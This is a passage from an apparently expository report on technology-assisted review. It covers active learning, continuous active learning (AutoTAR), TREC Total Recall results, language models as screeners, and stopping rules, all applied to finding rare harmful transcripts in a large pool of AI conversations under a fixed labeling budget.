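**Coverage of clusters** has a similar weakness if the search ignores the classifier's scores. Labeling one random transcript from each of the 1,000 clusters in the earlier example has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a given group of ten. Labeling the highest-scoring transcript in each cluster is better, because a transcript about forging medical records has to outrank only other medical conversations, not all the fraud. If each harmful transcript were 20 times as likely as each harmless one to have the highest score in its cluster, the chance would rise to 17 percent.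 With 1,000 labels, the search would then find 1.7 of the ten small groups on average.

Using **several seeds** is usually the easiest remedy, though it helps less than one might expect. In *An Exploration of Total Recall with Multiple Manual Seedings*, Pickens, Gricks and colleagues had four people independently choose starting documents for each of 34 topics in a collection of about 290,000 emails, then compared searches from each person's documents with a search from all of them combined. Judging by eye from the recall curves, they rated the combined start better than the best individual one on 5 topics, equal to it on 16, and no better than the worst on another 5. The benefit may be limited partly because people tend to find the same documents. The four people together read roughly 100 emails for each topic, but only 64 of those were different.

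**A second independent search** can find positives that the first one ranked low, especially if it uses a different embedding or type of classifier. Pickens and colleagues looked at highly ranked emails that only one of two methods had found and that the official assessors had never judged. They thought a fairly large number were relevant for some topics and almost none for others. The company could set aside 1,000 labels for a second search, start it from non-fraud seeds, and reuse the existing fraud labels to avoid paying for them again.

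### Evidence that greedy reviews reach most kinds

Legal reviewers usually use the greedy policy. In continuous active learning, they repeatedly label the top-ranked documents and retrain the classifier. Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols* found that this generally gave better results than uncertainty sampling. However, such a review could reach high overall recall and still miss whole kinds of relevant documents.

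Cormack and Grossman (2015) simulated continuous active learning in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. They report that it reached high recall for each facet of a topic, meaning each identifiable kind of relevant document.

*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a test in which several teams used the same emails and topics as Pickens and colleagues. The emails came from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida, and the topics included billboards and slot machines. Assessors sorted the relevant emails into 348 folders, about ten per topic. The continuous active learning methods averaged about 95 percent recall over the topics at their declared stopping points, and average recall over the folders was not substantially different. If those methods had missed one folder in ten entirely, the folder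 average would have been roughly ten points lower. The good result is not explained by positives being more common than in the transcript pool, since they were rarer in 11 of the 34 topics.

This is compatible with the missed cluster effect, because Velipasaoglu and colleagues used uncertainty sampling and stopped after 200 rounds, while the legal reviews used the greedy policy and continued until they had found nearly everything they could.

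The folder test may still make greedy reviews look better than they are, because nobody read all the emails. The assessors found relevant emails with their own searches and machine learning, and the evaluation treated unjudged emails as irrelevant. If the assessors missed a whole kind of relevant email, no method lost recall for missing it too. Pickens and colleagues noticed that on almost half of the topics, the standard greedy method selected almost no unjudged emails, while their own method selected many. They suggest their method may have found a facet that the assessors missed, but draw no firm conclusion.

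The folders were also easier to reach than the small groups of transcripts. They held about 100 emails on average, if each email went into one folder, and emails about different aspects of a billboard dispute are likely to share names and vocabulary. Transcripts about fraud have much less in common with transcripts about dangerous medical advice. The evidence supports using the greedy policy within one kind of harm, given enough labels, but is much weaker support for expecting a search that starts from fraud to reach ten unrelated kinds.

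### When a greedy search moves on by itself

A greedy search leaves its first group once the remaining items there score lower than items elsewhere. With the nearest-neighbor classifier, the search must first label every transcript that has a known positive neighbor. If the group has 400 fraud transcripts and 1,600 harmless ones with such neighbors, the search leaves after about 2,000 labels. If it has 10,000 such harmless transcripts, the budget runs out before the search leaves.

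Searching outside the group is only useful if the classifier scores some unexplored transcripts higher than others. In this example, they all have the same probability of 0.05 percent, so using the remaining 3,000 labels there would be little better than labeling at random, and would find about 0.3 of the missing positives on average.

A classifier that learns general features has a better chance. It may learn from the harmless transcripts around the fraud group that detailed help with deceiving someone, rather than the topic of banking, makes a conversation harmful. Transcripts about forging medical records also contain such help, so they could rank above most of the pool once all the fraud transcripts have been labeled. Labeling one would raise the scores of the other nine.

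Pickens and colleagues saw a search recover in a way that fits this description. On a topic about extracting water for bottling, their greedy review found a moderate share of relevant emails at first, then few for a long stretch, and then many. Relevant emails were a tenth as common around the 400th email reviewed as around the 900th. They do not explain the gap, but a second group of relevant emails would produce it.

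Whether the company can get through such a gap depends on how many labels it has for each positive. *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) reports that the number of labels needed for high recall grows in proportion to the number of relevant documents. The company has ten labels for every positive, which leaves room for a long stretch without finding any. With 500 labels for 500 positives, a greedy search would probably never leave the fraud group.

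### Signs of tunnel vision

A high success rate is not evidence of a healthy search. In the drug experiment, 83 percent of the items that ENS labeled were positive, yet its score was equivalent to finding fewer than four of each kind. The following signs are more informative:

- The number of positives keeps growing, but the number of kinds does not. The experts should record the kind of harm with every positive label so that the company can plot both numbers.
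- New positives are nearly always very similar to earlier ones. The company can check this by measuring the distance from each new positive to the closest one it already had.
- Almost all the positives trace back to one seed, even though the search started with several.
- Large parts of the pool have no expert labels, although the judge model flags transcripts there.
- Harmful transcripts from user complaints or a second search have very low scores.

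Each sign can also appear when the search has not missed any kind of positive. If fraud were the only kind of harm in the pool, the number of kinds found would stop growing, and the new positives would look alike.

A more direct test is to leave one known kind of harm out of the seeds and see whether the search reaches it. If the company has ten transcripts about forged medical records, it can hide their labels, start the search from fraud transcripts, and check where the classifier ranks the ten after every batch. If they are still near the bottom after 2,000 labels, the search is unlikely to reach other kinds of harm that differ as much from fraud, and the company should start directed exploration while it has labels left.

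## Reviewing until nearly everything is found

Lawyers and medical researchers often have to keep reading until they have found nearly all the positives, which is a stricter goal than finding as many as a fixed budget allows. In a US lawsuit, one side can ask for all the documents on a subject, and the other side must search its own files for them. Cormack and Grossman note that the searching side may have little incentive to search well, so they prefer a method that leaves it few choices. In a systematic review, researchers combine the results of existing studies on a question. If the studies they miss are mostly ones in which a drug did not work, the drug will look more effective than it is.

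### How much recall is enough

The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure do not set a minimum recall. They limit a search when its burden outweighs its likely benefit, given the money at stake, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman treat how much recall is enough as a legal question and measure how much reading each level of recall takes. A lawyer can use these measurements to argue that reading 5,000 more documents to find another 20 relevant ones would be disproportionate. Their main benchmark, which is not a legal threshold, is 75 percent recall, the level that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment demanded.

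Medical reviews have no universal threshold either. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models as screeners, advises researchers to choose a minimum recall suited to the type of review before they start. Missing studies probably matters less in a quick overview of a field than in a review that will guide treatment. Studies of screening tools often report results at 95 percent recall, but this convention for comparing tools does not show that missing one study in 20 is harmless.

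### The AutoTAR procedure

Continuous active learning is the greedy policy without a fixed budget. AutoTAR, which Cormack and Grossman published in 2015, is a version that needs no tuning for a particular topic or collection:

1. Find one relevant document with a search, or write one from the description of the topic. Label it relevant.
2. Set the batch size B to 1.
3. Draw 100 random documents and temporarily label them not relevant.
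4. Train a classifier on all the labeled documents. AutoTAR uses a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.
5. Remove the 100 random documents from the training set.
6. Have a reviewer label the B unread documents with the highest scores, and add them to the training set.
7. Increase B by B/10, rounded up to a whole number.
8. Repeat from step 3 until the reviewer has found enough.

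Growing batches keep the early rounds small, when the classifier has the most to learn. In the researchers' experiments, they needed about as many rounds as fixed batches of 1,000. With the company's 5,000 labels, AutoTAR would train 47 times. The first 11 batches would contain 66 transcripts in total, while the 46th would contain 446.

An earlier version of AutoTAR started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search and used batches of 1,000. Cormack and Grossman compared the two versions on the four legal topics from the earlier comparison of seeds, and AutoTAR reached 75 percent recall with 500 to 1,400 fewer documents than its predecessor. The two did equally well at very high recall, so the changes save reading only in the earlier part of a review.

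### Three ways to train the classifier

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman compared the earlier version with two methods that legal software companies sold as "predictive coding". *Simple active learning* picks training documents by uncertainty sampling, then stops training and has reviewers read down the final ranking. *Simple passive learning* is the same except that it picks training documents at random.

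The comparison used four topics from a legal search exercise and four real legal matters, in collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Labels from earlier reviews served as the reviewer's decisions. The table shows how many documents, in thousands and including the training documents, the reviewer had to read to reach 75 percent recall.

| Review task | Relevant documents | Prevalence | Continuous active | Simple active | Simple passive |
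|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 2,454 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| Accounting standard | 9,514 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football and gambling | 8,850 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Matter A | 4,001 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Matter B | 6,236 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Matter C | 1,170 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Matter D | 15,926 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

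Over all eight tasks, continuous active learning needed 75,000 documents, simple active learning 83,000, and simple passive learning, which trains on randomly chosen documents, 365,000. Passive learning did worst on the three tasks with the rarest relevant documents, where it needed about 8 to 16 times as many documents as continuous active learning.

The small gap between the two active methods understates the practical difference, because the results for simple active learning use the best training-set size for each task, which nobody could know in advance. With 2,000 training documents, simple active learning needed 237,000 documents for the prepaid deals and 210,000 for matter A. With 8,000, it needed only 10,000 and 12,000, respectively. Continuous active learning does not require choosing a training-set size.

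The method depends on a usable starting set. In the search for financial forecasts, Cormack and Grossman replaced the keyword results with 1,000 random documents, of which only two were relevant. The number of documents that had to be read rose from 6,000 to 637,000, most of the collection.

### Automatic and human-directed searches

In 2015 and 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public test called the Total Recall Track. NIST's *Overview* gives the track's goal as recall "as close as practicable to 100%". Teams submitted documents to a server, which immediately revealed whether each one was relevant. Automatic systems worked alone, while people on human-directed teams could also run searches and read documents before deciding what to submit. The organizers supplied a baseline system that, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2015), was essentially AutoTAR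 with logistic regression in place of the support vector machine.

The next table gives average recall for the baseline and the two human-directed teams of 2016 on the 34 topics about Jeb Bush's emails. R is the number of relevant emails for a topic, about 1,060 on average.

| Emails submitted | Baseline | eDiscovery Team | Pickens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 71% | 67% | 51% |
| 2R + 1,000 | 96% | 85% | 84% |
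| 4R + 1,000 | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| When the team judged the result reasonable | 95% | 74% | 74% |

The bottom row partly reflects when each team chose to stop, but the human-directed teams were also behind after equal numbers of submissions. Grossman and colleagues report that no run in either year consistently reached higher recall than the baseline with less effort. A few automatic systems seemed to do slightly better on some collections, but they were far slower. One took more than a week on 2.1 million emails that the baseline processed in several hours.

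Grossman and Cormack helped organize the track and also developed the baseline, so the test might have favored their method. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) checked for this bias in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*. The eDiscovery Team had read more than 100 emails per topic before submitting its choices. When the researchers allowed the other two systems the same number of reviewed emails before submission, the baseline found 79 percent of the relevant emails, compared with 67 percent for the eDiscovery Team and 61 percent for Pickens and colleagues.

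Pickens and colleagues had suspected that many of the unjudged emails they submitted were relevant. One of the three researchers read a sample without knowing which emails the assessors had judged. He considered 79 percent of the judged emails relevant but only 10 percent of the unjudged ones. This is some evidence against a large hidden advantage for the baseline, although judgments from a reader with no connection to the baseline would have been more convincing.

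People did better in some cases. The eDiscovery Team's three lawyers reported that they were clearly ahead in 2015 on the one topic that required legal analysis. In an older test, searchers at the University of Waterloo spent about two hours on each of 50 topics. Cormack and Grossman found that AutoTAR needed less reading for the vast majority of these topics, but when a topic had very few relevant documents, the searchers sometimes found them and AutoTAR did not. Positives in the transcripts are also rare and take expert judgment to recognize, so the company should have people keep searching for new seeds even after the classifier starts to work well.

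Measured recall also depends on who labels the documents. The baseline had reached 95 percent recall at its stopping point according to the original assessors' labels. When three other assessors labeled a sample of emails, recall at the same point was 86 percent by their majority vote and 67 to 72 percent by any one assessor's labels. When positives are rare, a few false positives in an assessor's labels can greatly lower measured recall, because each one looks like a document the search missed. Requiring 95 percent recall therefore means little unless both sides agree on who decides what is relevant.

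### Screening studies for systematic reviews

Medical researchers usually screen titles and abstracts before reading full papers. They often measure the benefit of a ranking as *work saved over sampling*, which is recall minus the share of records they have read. Suppose a literature search returns 10,000 abstracts, and the researchers reach 95 percent recall after reading 3,000. In random order they would have read about 9,500, so the ranking spared them about 6,500 abstracts, or 65 percent of the collection.

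The highest possible saving at 95 percent recall is 0.95 × (1 − p), where p is the prevalence. If 10 percent of the abstracts are relevant, no ranking can save more than 85.5 percent. On the Bush emails, where relevant documents were much rarer, the baseline reached 96 percent recall after about 3,100 of 290,099 emails, a saving of 95 percent. The same system would not necessarily save as much on medical abstracts.

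Savings in medical screening are hard to predict from one review to the next. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) describes Abstrackr, an early active-learning tool, as reducing work in some cases but performing unevenly. Abstrackr could also miss more relevant studies when it had little training data. A review with only a few relevant studies gives any classifier little to learn from, so the average saving across large reviews may overstate the saving in a small one. Rayyan, a later tool, uses continuous active learning to reorder the abstracts and leaves the decisions to the researchers.

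Work saved over sampling is also a poor measure for the transcript pool. Reaching 95 percent recall with 5,000 labels would save 94.5 percent, and reaching it with 50,000 would save 90 percent. The two percentages look similar, although the second search needs ten times as many labels. The number of labels per positive is more informative.

### Language models as screeners

A language model can apply written criteria to an abstract without any labeled examples. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports tests of several models for a browser-based screening tool. With a low threshold, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 97.5 percent recall and 38.9 percent precision. Accepting any abstract that either of two cheaper models flagged gave 95.4 percent recall and 48.4 percent precision. Researchers who checked everything the cheaper pair flagged would read about two abstracts for every relevant study in the collection.

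At the same recall, the newer models were no more precise than the tool's existing setup. Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview remained the tool's more accurate option, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became the default at roughly one sixth of the cost. Flash Lite processed 1,993 records in about 20 seconds. At that speed, a million abstracts would take less than three hours, but transcripts would usually take longer because they contain more text.

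Good results on one set of abstracts may not carry over to another. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* cites a 2024 test of four open models on ten published reviews, in which the models could find most of the relevant studies but also flagged many irrelevant ones. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) warns that performance may be inconsistent across medical topics. Its method sends every abstract to a cheap model first and passes the ones with low confidence scores to a stronger model. It misses any relevant study that the first model confidently rejects.

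A model trained for one review may do better. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports large improvements and few missed studies after training a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The paper proposes using such models at least as second screeners, alongside a person.

### Replacing the reviewer or joining the loop

The results of a legal case study from June 2026 seemed to support replacing much of the review with a language model. The law firm Redgrave used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. A generative tool from the software company Relativity labeled each document according to written prompts. Separately, contract lawyers read 34,409 of the documents in the order that Relativity's active learning tool suggested. An expert's labels for 1,000 random documents, 73 of them relevant, served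 as the standard. The generative tool had 87.7 percent recall and 28.6 percent precision, while the active learning review had 64.4 percent recall and 39.2 percent precision.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the two results describe different tasks. In the active learning review, a document counted only if the contract lawyers also called it relevant. They had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert accepted, and no ranking could make up for that. The generative tool's choices did not have to pass this check. Under the same rules, recall was as follows:

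| Who makes the final decision | Generative tool | Active learning tool |
|---|---|---|
| The contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The tool | 88% | 97.2% |

The 97.2 percent figure is less impressive given that the active learning tool had put forward about three-quarters of the collection. A more useful comparison is with S-CAL, a version of continuous active learning in which people label only a sample. With 2,000 labels from the contract lawyers, S-CAL roughly matched the generative tool. Preparing the documents took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds. Relativity declined to give Cormack and Grossman the pricing details they needed to compare costs.

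Cormack and Grossman are defending methods they developed. The sample also leaves a wide margin of error, so the generative tool's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 94 percent. On its strict setting, the tool agreed with the expert more than the contract lawyers or S-CAL did. It scored 42 percent, compared with 32 percent for the lawyers and 36 percent for S-CAL, where agreement is the number of documents that two reviewers both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. However, the subject had received heavy press coverage, which may have given the model help it wouldn't get with an obscure dispute.

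A language model can also do the labeling inside an active learning loop. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, describe a search as a series of choices between reading further down an existing ranking and creating a new one. Continuous active learning creates a new ranking by retraining its classifier, whereas a language model can create one by writing a new query. The framework counts a document judged by a language model the same as one labeled by a human, although the two cost the company very different amounts. A model's consistent errors could also steer the search.

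Whether neural rankers outperform logistic regression is less clear. Logistic regression and support vector machines gave similar results in most of the 2014 experiments. One team at the 2015 Total Recall Track used a neural network to represent documents, but no team consistently beat the baseline. Rankers have improved since then, and Huo and colleagues found that both the retrieval method and the search policy can materially affect performance. Logistic regression is still a sensible first choice for the company, but a neural ranker could be worth testing on old labeled transcripts.

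### Rarer positives than in the legal reviews

Relevant documents made up 0.25 to 3.92 percent of the collections in the 2014 comparison, which is 5 to 78 times the prevalence of positives in the transcript pool. They made up 7.3 percent of Redgrave's collection, which is 146 times the prevalence in the transcript pool.

A search with a good seed can work well even when prevalence is low. One topic in the Bush emails, a trademark dispute involving the Bacardi company, had 38 relevant emails among 290,099. That prevalence, 0.013 percent, is about a quarter of the transcript pool's. Grossman and colleagues report that the baseline found 97 percent of the relevant emails within the first 83 reviewed. Adding clearly irrelevant documents to a pool hardly increases the number that reviewers must read, because the classifier ranks them near the bottom.

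The 2014 comparison suggests a more cautious estimate. Continuous active learning needed 1.5 to 1.7 labels per relevant document to reach 75 percent recall on tasks with prevalence above 1 percent, but 3.3 to 4.6 on tasks below 0.5 percent. At 4.6 labels per positive, the company would need about 1,700 labels to find 375 harmful transcripts. Rarity may not fully explain the difference, because three of the four low-prevalence tasks also had the least accurate simulated reviewers.

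By this measure, 5,000 labels would be more than enough. But harmful transcripts vary more than emails on one legal topic, so the legal results are a better guide to searching for one familiar kind of fraud than to searching for every kind of harm.

Low prevalence hurts direct screening by a language model more, as the earlier judge examples showed. In Redgrave's sample, the generative tool's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents, or 17 percent. At the same error rates, only about one in 395 of the transcripts it flagged would be harmful. The tool might well raise fewer false alarms on ordinary transcripts, but the company would probably still need a ranking to decide which flagged transcripts to read first.

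## Deciding when to stop

AutoTAR runs until the reviewer has found enough positives, but the reviewer does not know how many are left. A stopping rule bases the decision on what the reviewer can see, such as the labels so far and the classifier's scores. It does not prove that recall is high, which requires a recall certificate, usually based on a random sample.

Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, classify stopping rules by their effect on the search and by what supports them. In the first classification, *standoff* rules don't change which items are selected, so they work with any review software. *Interventional* rules change which items the reviewer sees, and *hybrid* rules alternate between normal selection and another kind. In the second, *heuristics* rely on patterns from past reviews, while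 *certification* rules give a formal statistical estimate or guarantee.

A formal estimate can still be badly wrong if its assumptions fail. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some stopping rules. Bron and colleagues count Quant, which adds up a classifier's probabilities, as a certification rule, but *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), which introduced Quant, calls it a heuristic.

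Changing how documents are selected makes estimation easier but finds positives more slowly. AutoStop, an interventional rule, draws documents at random, favoring those near the top of the ranking. Because each document's chance of selection is known, AutoStop can estimate the total number of positives without bias. Bron and colleagues found that, even with a perfect stopping point, AutoStop required reading 51 percent of a collection on average to reach 95 percent recall, compared with 22 percent for AutoTAR. It also needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and this grows with the square of the collection's size, so a million transcripts would need about 89 terabytes unless the company split the pool.

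### A run of negatives

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of negatives in a row. Researchers often combine it with other conditions, as in the SAFE procedure. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) applied SAFE to 15,808 records. The screeners first read 158 records chosen at random and found eight relevant ones, so they estimated that there were about 800 in all. They then stopped once they had found all the key records, read at least 10 percent of the collection, read twice as many records as they estimated were relevant, and seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. In the transcript pool, the 10 percent condition alone would require 100,000 labels.

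A run of negatives is weak evidence when positives are rare. Suppose 0.5 percent of the next transcripts in the ranking are harmful, which is still ten times the rate in the whole pool. The chance that the next 200 are all harmless is

(1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.37.

If 0.5 percent of the items being labeled are positive, the chance that the next 50 are all negative is 78 percent. It falls to 5 percent only for a run of about 600. These figures understate the risk of stopping too early, because the rule is checked after every label. If the rate stayed at 0.5 percent, a search that stops after 200 negatives in a row would on average last only about 345 more labels and find fewer than two more positives.

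*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which reviews stopped after 50 negatives in a row. On some collections, one run in 20 ended with recall of 53 percent or less. Yet the most common amount of work saved was zero. *Strategizing AI utilization for psychological literature screening* explains how a single rule can stop a search too early when the ranking is poor and too late when the ranking is good.

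When screening stops after a run of irrelevant studies, no single run length seems to work for every review. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings of five published reviews and recorded the longest run of irrelevant studies between two relevant ones in each simulation. A rule that stops after a shorter run would miss at least one relevant study. The average longest run was 2 percent of the collection in one review and 31 percent in another, and the highest in any simulation was 61 percent. This test is strict because it requires finding every relevant study.

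Another approach is to estimate the number of relevant studies from a random sample and stop once the search has found that many. In one set of simulations, this worked only 2 percent of the time. In about 40 percent of the simulations the estimate was too high, so the search would have continued to the end, and in the rest it missed at least one relevant study.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of 96 reviews that excluded records automatically did not report a stopping criterion.

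### The knee in the curve of positives found

A graph of positives found against labels used usually rises steeply and then flattens. The *knee method*, from Cormack and Grossman, looks for the bend. After s labels, it draws a straight line from the start of the curve to the current point and finds the label i at which the curve is farthest from that line. It then compares the slopes before and after i:

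ρ(s) = [Rel(i) / i] ÷ [(Rel(s) − Rel(i) + 1) / (s − i)],

where Rel(s) is the number of positives found after s labels. The search stops when s is at least 1,000 and ρ(s) is at least 156 − min(Rel(s), 150).

Suppose the company finds 380 harmful transcripts with its first 1,000 labels and 20 with the next 1,000. The slopes are 0.38 and 0.021, so their ratio, ρ, is about 18. The threshold is 6 for any search with at least 150 positives, so this search stops. With 20 positives the threshold would be 136, which makes a search for a small class less likely to stop on too little evidence. The method's target is 70 percent recall, and it has no setting to change this.

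A variant called the *budget method* stops when ρ(s) is at least 6 and the search has used at least 10·C/Rel(s) labels, where C is the size of the pool, or when the searcher has read three-quarters of the pool. Despite the name, the searcher does not set a budget. The label minimum is based on the number of random labels it would take to find ten positives. In the transcript pool, this minimum is at least 20,000 labels, even if the company has found all 500 positives.

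Other rules do not depend on the shape of the curve. Stopping after a fixed number of labels makes the workload known in advance but does not adapt to the pool. The "2399" rule stops after 2,399 + 1.2·R labels, where R is the number of positives found. The 2,399 comes from the sample size needed to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread ones to within two percentage points, which is 40 times the prevalence in the transcripts.

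### Estimating how many positives are left

**Quant** estimates recall by summing the classifier's predicted probabilities over the labeled items and dividing by their sum over the whole pool. It uses predicted probabilities even for items whose labels are known, so that an error that makes all the probabilities too high affects both sums and partly cancels out. The search stops when the estimate reaches the target recall.

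QuantCI waits until the lower end of an approximate 95 percent interval reaches the target. This lower end is

L/(L + U) − 2√[V_L/(L + U)² + L²(V_L + V_U)/(L + U)⁴],

where V_L and V_U are the sums of p(1 − p) over the labeled and unlabeled items. If L = 400, U = 100, V_L = 50 and V_U = 100, the estimate is 80 percent and the lower end is about 75 percent.

The interval accounts for chance but not for errors in the classifier's probabilities, and even tiny errors add up in a large pool. Suppose 400 harmful transcripts have been found and 100 remain among 995,000 unread ones, so that true recall is 80 percent and the correct average probability is about 0.0001. If the classifier's average is 0.001, U is 995 and estimated recall is 29 percent. If its average is 0.00001, U is about 10 and estimated recall is 98 percent.

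**Chao's estimator** comes from ecology, where researchers use repeated sightings to estimate the size of an animal population. Bron and colleagues replace the observers with five search methods that take turns choosing documents. Four are different classifiers and one picks at random. If exactly one method has found f₁ of the relevant documents and exactly two methods have found f₂, the estimated number that all of them have missed is

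f₁² / (2·f₂).

Many documents found only once suggest that many others remain unfound. In one collection with 120 relevant documents, the methods had found 92 after 500 labels, 40 of them once and 33 twice. The estimated total is 92 + 40²/66 ≈ 116, with a 95 percent interval from 103 to 145. A cautious version of the rule divides the number found by the upper end of the interval, giving an estimated recall of 64 percent, compared with a true recall of 77 percent.

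When some documents are harder to find than others, the estimator gives only a lower bound on the number of missing positives. The random method, which chooses about a fifth of the documents, finds almost no positives when they are rare.

**Counting processes** model the rate at which positives appear along the ranking. If λ(x) is the fitted rate at position x, the expected number of positives left after s labels in a pool of n items is the integral of λ(x) from s to n. This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the labeled items. Suppose that after 3,000 labels one new label in 50 is positive, and the rate is falling by about 3 percent every 100 labels. If it keeps falling by the same percentage, 60 positives remain. If it falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, about 350 remain. The two curves may be hard to tell apart over the labeled part of the ranking.

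### Learning when to stop

RLStop uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It trains on fully labeled collections, and after each batch it chooses whether to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) extends it to GRLStop, a single model that can handle different recall targets. GRLStop divides the ranking into 100 equal batches. Its neural network receives the share of positives in each batch the reviewer has read, a classifier's estimate for each unread batch, the number of batches read, and the recall target.

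If the search reaches the target in batch T of B, the total reward for stopping after batch i is

(i/T)^m for i ≤ T, and ((B − i)/(B − T))^n for i > T.

The program earns the maximum reward, 1, when it stops exactly at the target. Suppose the target falls in batch 40 of 100. With m = n = 1, stopping at batch 20 or at batch 70 earns 0.5. With m = 4 and n = 0.25, stopping at batch 20 earns 0.06 and stopping at batch 70 earns 0.84, so the program learns to stop late rather than early.

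On six collections, GRLStop almost always gave the best recall for the amount of reading. But when the target was 90 percent recall, it reached that level on only 64 to 77 percent of the topics in four of the collections. It reached it on 94 percent of the topics about Jeb Bush's emails, where it read about 1 percent of the emails whether the target was 70, 80 or 90 percent.

That 1 percent is a single batch, the least GRLStop can review before stopping. In the transcript pool, one batch would be 10,000 transcripts, twice the label budget. The company could use smaller batches, but it would also need fully labeled collections similar to its own to train GRLStop.

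### Comparative tests

Yang and colleagues ran 450 searches, covering 45 subjects, on a sample of about 161,000 news articles. The table shows the root mean squared error in recall at the stopping point and the amount of reading as a multiple of the minimum possible. If a search stopped too early, the amount includes the extra reading needed to reach the target from there. The second-to-last rule stops when no unread item has more than a 10 percent probability of being positive, and the last stops when a batch of 200 contains at most 20 positives.

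| Rule | Error, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 70% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantCI | 21 points | 14 points | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Quant | 27 | 22 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Knee | 18 | 17 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Budget method | 18 | 14 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 2399 | 26 | 30 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Probability cutoff | 33 | 39 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| One poor batch | 50 | 63 | 13.7 | 10.3 |

QuantCI's advantage was clearest at targets of 50 percent and below, where most other rules stopped far too late because they ignore the target. At higher targets, the knee method was about as good.

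Bron and colleagues got a very different result for Quant. They ran each rule 30 times on each of 94 collections from systematic reviews. Most collections had a few thousand documents, and prevalence was typically about 2 percent. For rules that accept a recall target, this table uses a target of 95 percent.

| Rule | Share of collection read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
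| Budget method | 35% | 97.0% | 76% |
| Chao, cautious version | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| 200 negatives in a row | 41% | 98.1% | 89% |
| 400 negatives in a row | 52% | 99.2% | 96% |
| Half the collection | 53% | 99.0% | 95% |
| AutoStop, cautious version | 74% | 98.2% | 89% |
| Quant | 82% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Knee | 82% | 99.3% | 93% |
| QuantCI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

QuantCI never stopped a search before the end, because the classifier greatly overestimated the number of relevant documents left. A likely reason is that the training sets had a much larger share of positives than the collections did. The knee method stopped only 34 percent of searches early, which Bron and colleagues attribute to collections with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

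The simple rule of stopping after a run of negatives appears to work well here, but a run of 200 documents was about 4 to 6 percent of a typical collection. The same share of the transcript pool would be 40,000 to 60,000 negatives in a row.

Three of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing one of the rules. Kempny and colleagues were not proposing a rule, but they tested only simple ones. None of the tests used prevalence as low as 0.05 percent in a pool of a million, so we can't tell from them which rule would be best for the transcripts.

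### When only one group has run out

A flat curve can mean the search has found every positive, or it can mean the search has exhausted one group. In the earlier example with 400 fraud transcripts and ten small groups, suppose the search finds all the fraud at a steady rate in its first 1,500 labels and then finds nothing. The slope before the bend is 0.27, so 23 negatives in a row are enough to meet the knee method's condition, and the search stops before it reaches any of the small groups.

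The estimators can all underestimate the number of missing positives when the searches have found only one group, such as fraud. If 20 of the fraud transcripts were found by exactly one search method, 60 by exactly two, and the rest by three or more, Chao's formula gives an estimate of only about three missing positives, even if other groups remain unfound. Using different classifiers helps only if at least some of them can find those groups. A counting process extrapolates the falling rate of fraud finds, and Quant adds almost nothing to its estimate for kinds of harm that the classifier scores near zero.

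In Pickens and colleagues' search for emails about water extraction, a rule that stopped during the long gap would have missed many relevant emails.

The company should therefore respond to a stop signal by first searching elsewhere. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a collection of AI risks drawn from published documents, used a mild version of this. After 50 irrelevant records in a row, the researchers switched to a different model and continued until they had seen another 50. The company could go further by restarting from different kinds of seeds or from transcripts that the judge model flagged, and stopping only after several such attempts find nothing.

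### Stopping when the goal is a budget

Most of these rules are designed to stop a search once it reaches a target level of recall, but the company wants to find as many harmful transcripts as possible with 5,000 labels. If it has already paid for the labels and cannot use them elsewhere, it has no reason to stop early. It should use stopping rules only to decide when to move its remaining labels to another part of the pool.

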